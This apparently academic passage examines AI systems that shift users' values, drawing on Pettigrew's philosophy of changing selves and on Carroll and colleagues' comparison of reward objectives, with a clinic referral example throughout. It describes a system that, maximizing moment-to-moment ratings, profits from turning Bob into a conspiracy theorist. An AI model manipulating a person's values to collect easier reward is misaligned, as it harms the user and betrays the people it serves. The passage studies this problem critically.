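The strongest reason in favor is that people learn. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers the view that a change in someone's values is really a change in her opinion about what is valuable. Opinions can improve with evidence, and under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, a person should take that into account now by making her present confidence in something equal the average of the confidence she expects to have later. If she thinks it equally likely that tomorrow she will be 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 65% confident today. By the same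 reasoning, a doctor who knew that two years of neurologists' reports would convince her to refer 18% of these patients should refer 18% now.

Pettigrew finds this principle too restrictive. It fails most clearly when the person expects to change her mind for bad reasons. If the doctor knew that she would come to favor 18% because a screen kept displaying "do not refer", she would have no reason to adopt that view early.

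Later approval, even when sincere, can also be a poor guide because it may come from a self that the decision created. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now and the child is born, she will love that particular child and won't wish that she had waited. Even so, most people would probably tell her to wait.

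Carroll and colleagues study this problem for AI systems. They describe a person by a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how she rates outcomes, including her beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change her state, so the designer has to choose which state's reward function to use for each step. Five of the eight objectives they compare resemble the referents above, although these objectives specify what a system should maximize rather than whom it should copy.

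| Whose ratings the system maximizes | Closest referent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those of her initial state $\theta_0$ | The doctor when the clinic collected the records | It can lock her into that state, or lead her to a life that she then hates |
| Those of her state $\theta_t$ at each moment | The doctor now | It can reward moving her into states that are easier to satisfy |
| Those of her final state $\theta_H$ | The last version of her that the system saw | It ignores her earlier objections to how she got there |
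| Those of the states she would pass through without the system | The doctor had she made every decision herself | It gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| Those of one state that the designers consider correct | The doctor after ideal reflection | Someone has to choose that state |

In their example, a man called Bob naturally rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further ones at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step loses 100 on the first step if it converts him and gains 100 on each later one, so over more than two steps its best policy is to convert him. A system that uses his initial ratings leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when that system arrives, it keeps him that way, even if he would otherwise recover.

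The early self can also be wrong about its own future. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial wish keeps encouraging him to write poetry even after he has come to dislike it.

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves with different values and gives each self a weight in the decision. He argues against the philosopher Richard Brandt's view that past selves should have no weight. In one of his examples, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music, but suddenly lost interest and now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practice and study, and their work helped win her place at university. Pettigrew compares her with a student who goes to university partly because her late grandmother, who made sacrifices for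 her education, would have wanted it. He thinks it reasonable in both cases to give the past wishes some weight, though he doesn't claim that this argument makes it a duty.

Someone who prefers television may wish that she enjoyed Handel, and the doctor may wish that she were less influenced by the screen. Pettigrew gives two reasons why asking people which values they would like to have doesn't remove the need for weights. Such wishes often change together with the values, so the question of whose wishes count comes up again. And if a person's wishes and values conflict, she could resolve the conflict by changing either one.

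L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand, so they can't say how much they would value the result. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether people know enough about their future values to weigh them. If Paul is right, the doctor of the first year shouldn't have a veto over everything that came later. But the later doctor isn't necessarily the better judge, since she may have changed for reasons unrelated to seeing more patients.

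Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids ranking the selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. For example, if both the earlier and the present doctor want every patient with a sudden, severe headache to see a neurologist, the system may encourage those referrals. They disagree about ordinary headaches, so the system shouldn't push her referral rate either way. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test. Carroll and colleagues consider this the test's main weakness, because a system that may act only where all the selves agree will often be of little use.

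### Learning and influence can look the same

These arguments all turn on why the person changed, and her decisions alone don't show that. The doctor's rate could have fallen to 18% in two ways:

- She read the neurologists' reports, saw that most of these referrals found nothing, and became more selective.
- She would have referred 27% by now anyway, but in one case out of three she adopts the system's usual answer, at first because it was on the screen and later out of habit. Two thirds of 27% is 18%.

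The second story also produces the pattern one might expect from learning, with fewer referrals for harmless headaches and more for alarming ones. Suppose she used to refer 90% of patients with alarming symptoms, so the system displays "refer" for them. If she adopts its answer in one case out of three, her referral rate for them rises to two thirds of 90% plus one third, or about 93%. A doctor who had learned which headaches matter could easily have the same two rates.

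A distribution-matching guarantee depends only on how the demonstrator and the imitator decide in each recorded situation. If both stories lead to the same probabilities, the divergence between imitator and doctor is the same in both, and so is any bound on it. More records wouldn't distinguish the stories, because every record is equally probable under both. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own model. A different story with the same states and numbers can make the influence on Bob look welcome, so the mathematics alone may not determine the right objective.

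Pettigrew's example of Bill and Brenda shows that the same decision can come from different states of mind. Bill has been a proud atheist all his life, but on his deathbed, terrified, he wants a priest. According to Pettigrew, Bill's values haven't changed, but fear is interfering with how he acts on them. Brenda converts after days in front of Michelangelo's Pietà, has a car accident on the way home and also wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values have changed. Someone who infers values only from choices has to draw the same conclusion about both, and an imitator trained only on their choices would copy both in the same way. The doctor may be like Bill if she still thinks 27% is right but follows the screen when she is tired.

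#### Why the cause matters

If the records contained everything the doctor reacts to, both stories would describe the same policy, and her patients would fare equally well under either. The stories would differ in the reasons to expect the new habit to be good. The neurologists' reports are evidence about headaches, but the system's suggestions are not, because they only repeat her own most common decision.

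In practice, the records are incomplete. Suppose four of the 400 patients are seriously ill but have ordinary-looking notes, and the doctor, working alone, would refer three of them because they look unwell. If she has learned to be selective, she still refers those three. If she has absorbed the system's habit, she drops one in three of these referrals and refers two. In both cases she refers 18% of patients overall and 18% of those with ordinary notes. An imitator that sees only the notes matches that rate exactly, but it chooses at random among the patients with ordinary notes, so on average it refers fewer than one of the four.

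The clinic could eventually detect the difference from the diagnoses, but it would need about 26 seriously ill patients to have an 80% chance of telling "two out of four" from "three out of four" at the 5% significance level. One doctor would take six and a half years to see that many, while 50 doctors who had all changed in the same way would see them between them in about seven weeks.

An AI system can also change people for the better, and people can change for the worse without one. The people who worked with an accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's experiment judged the moving dots better afterwards, while the sales representative began to cut corners with no AI system involved. A clinic that always copied the doctor as she would have been without the system would also lose any real improvements the system caused. So the clinic needs to know both what caused the change and whether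 the change was good.

Experiments can show whether the system caused the change. If the clinic hides the suggestion for a random half of the patients, it can measure how much seeing it affects the doctor's decisions at the time. This comparison misses an effect that has become a habit, as it has for this doctor, who refers 18% even when the system is down. To detect that, the clinics in a region could install the system for a random half of their doctors and compare the two groups after two years. If both groups started with a referral rate of 30%, and the rate fell to 18% with the system and 27% without it, the system would account for 9 points of the 12-point drop. The clinics would still need the patients' diagnoses to decide whether an imitator should copy the change.
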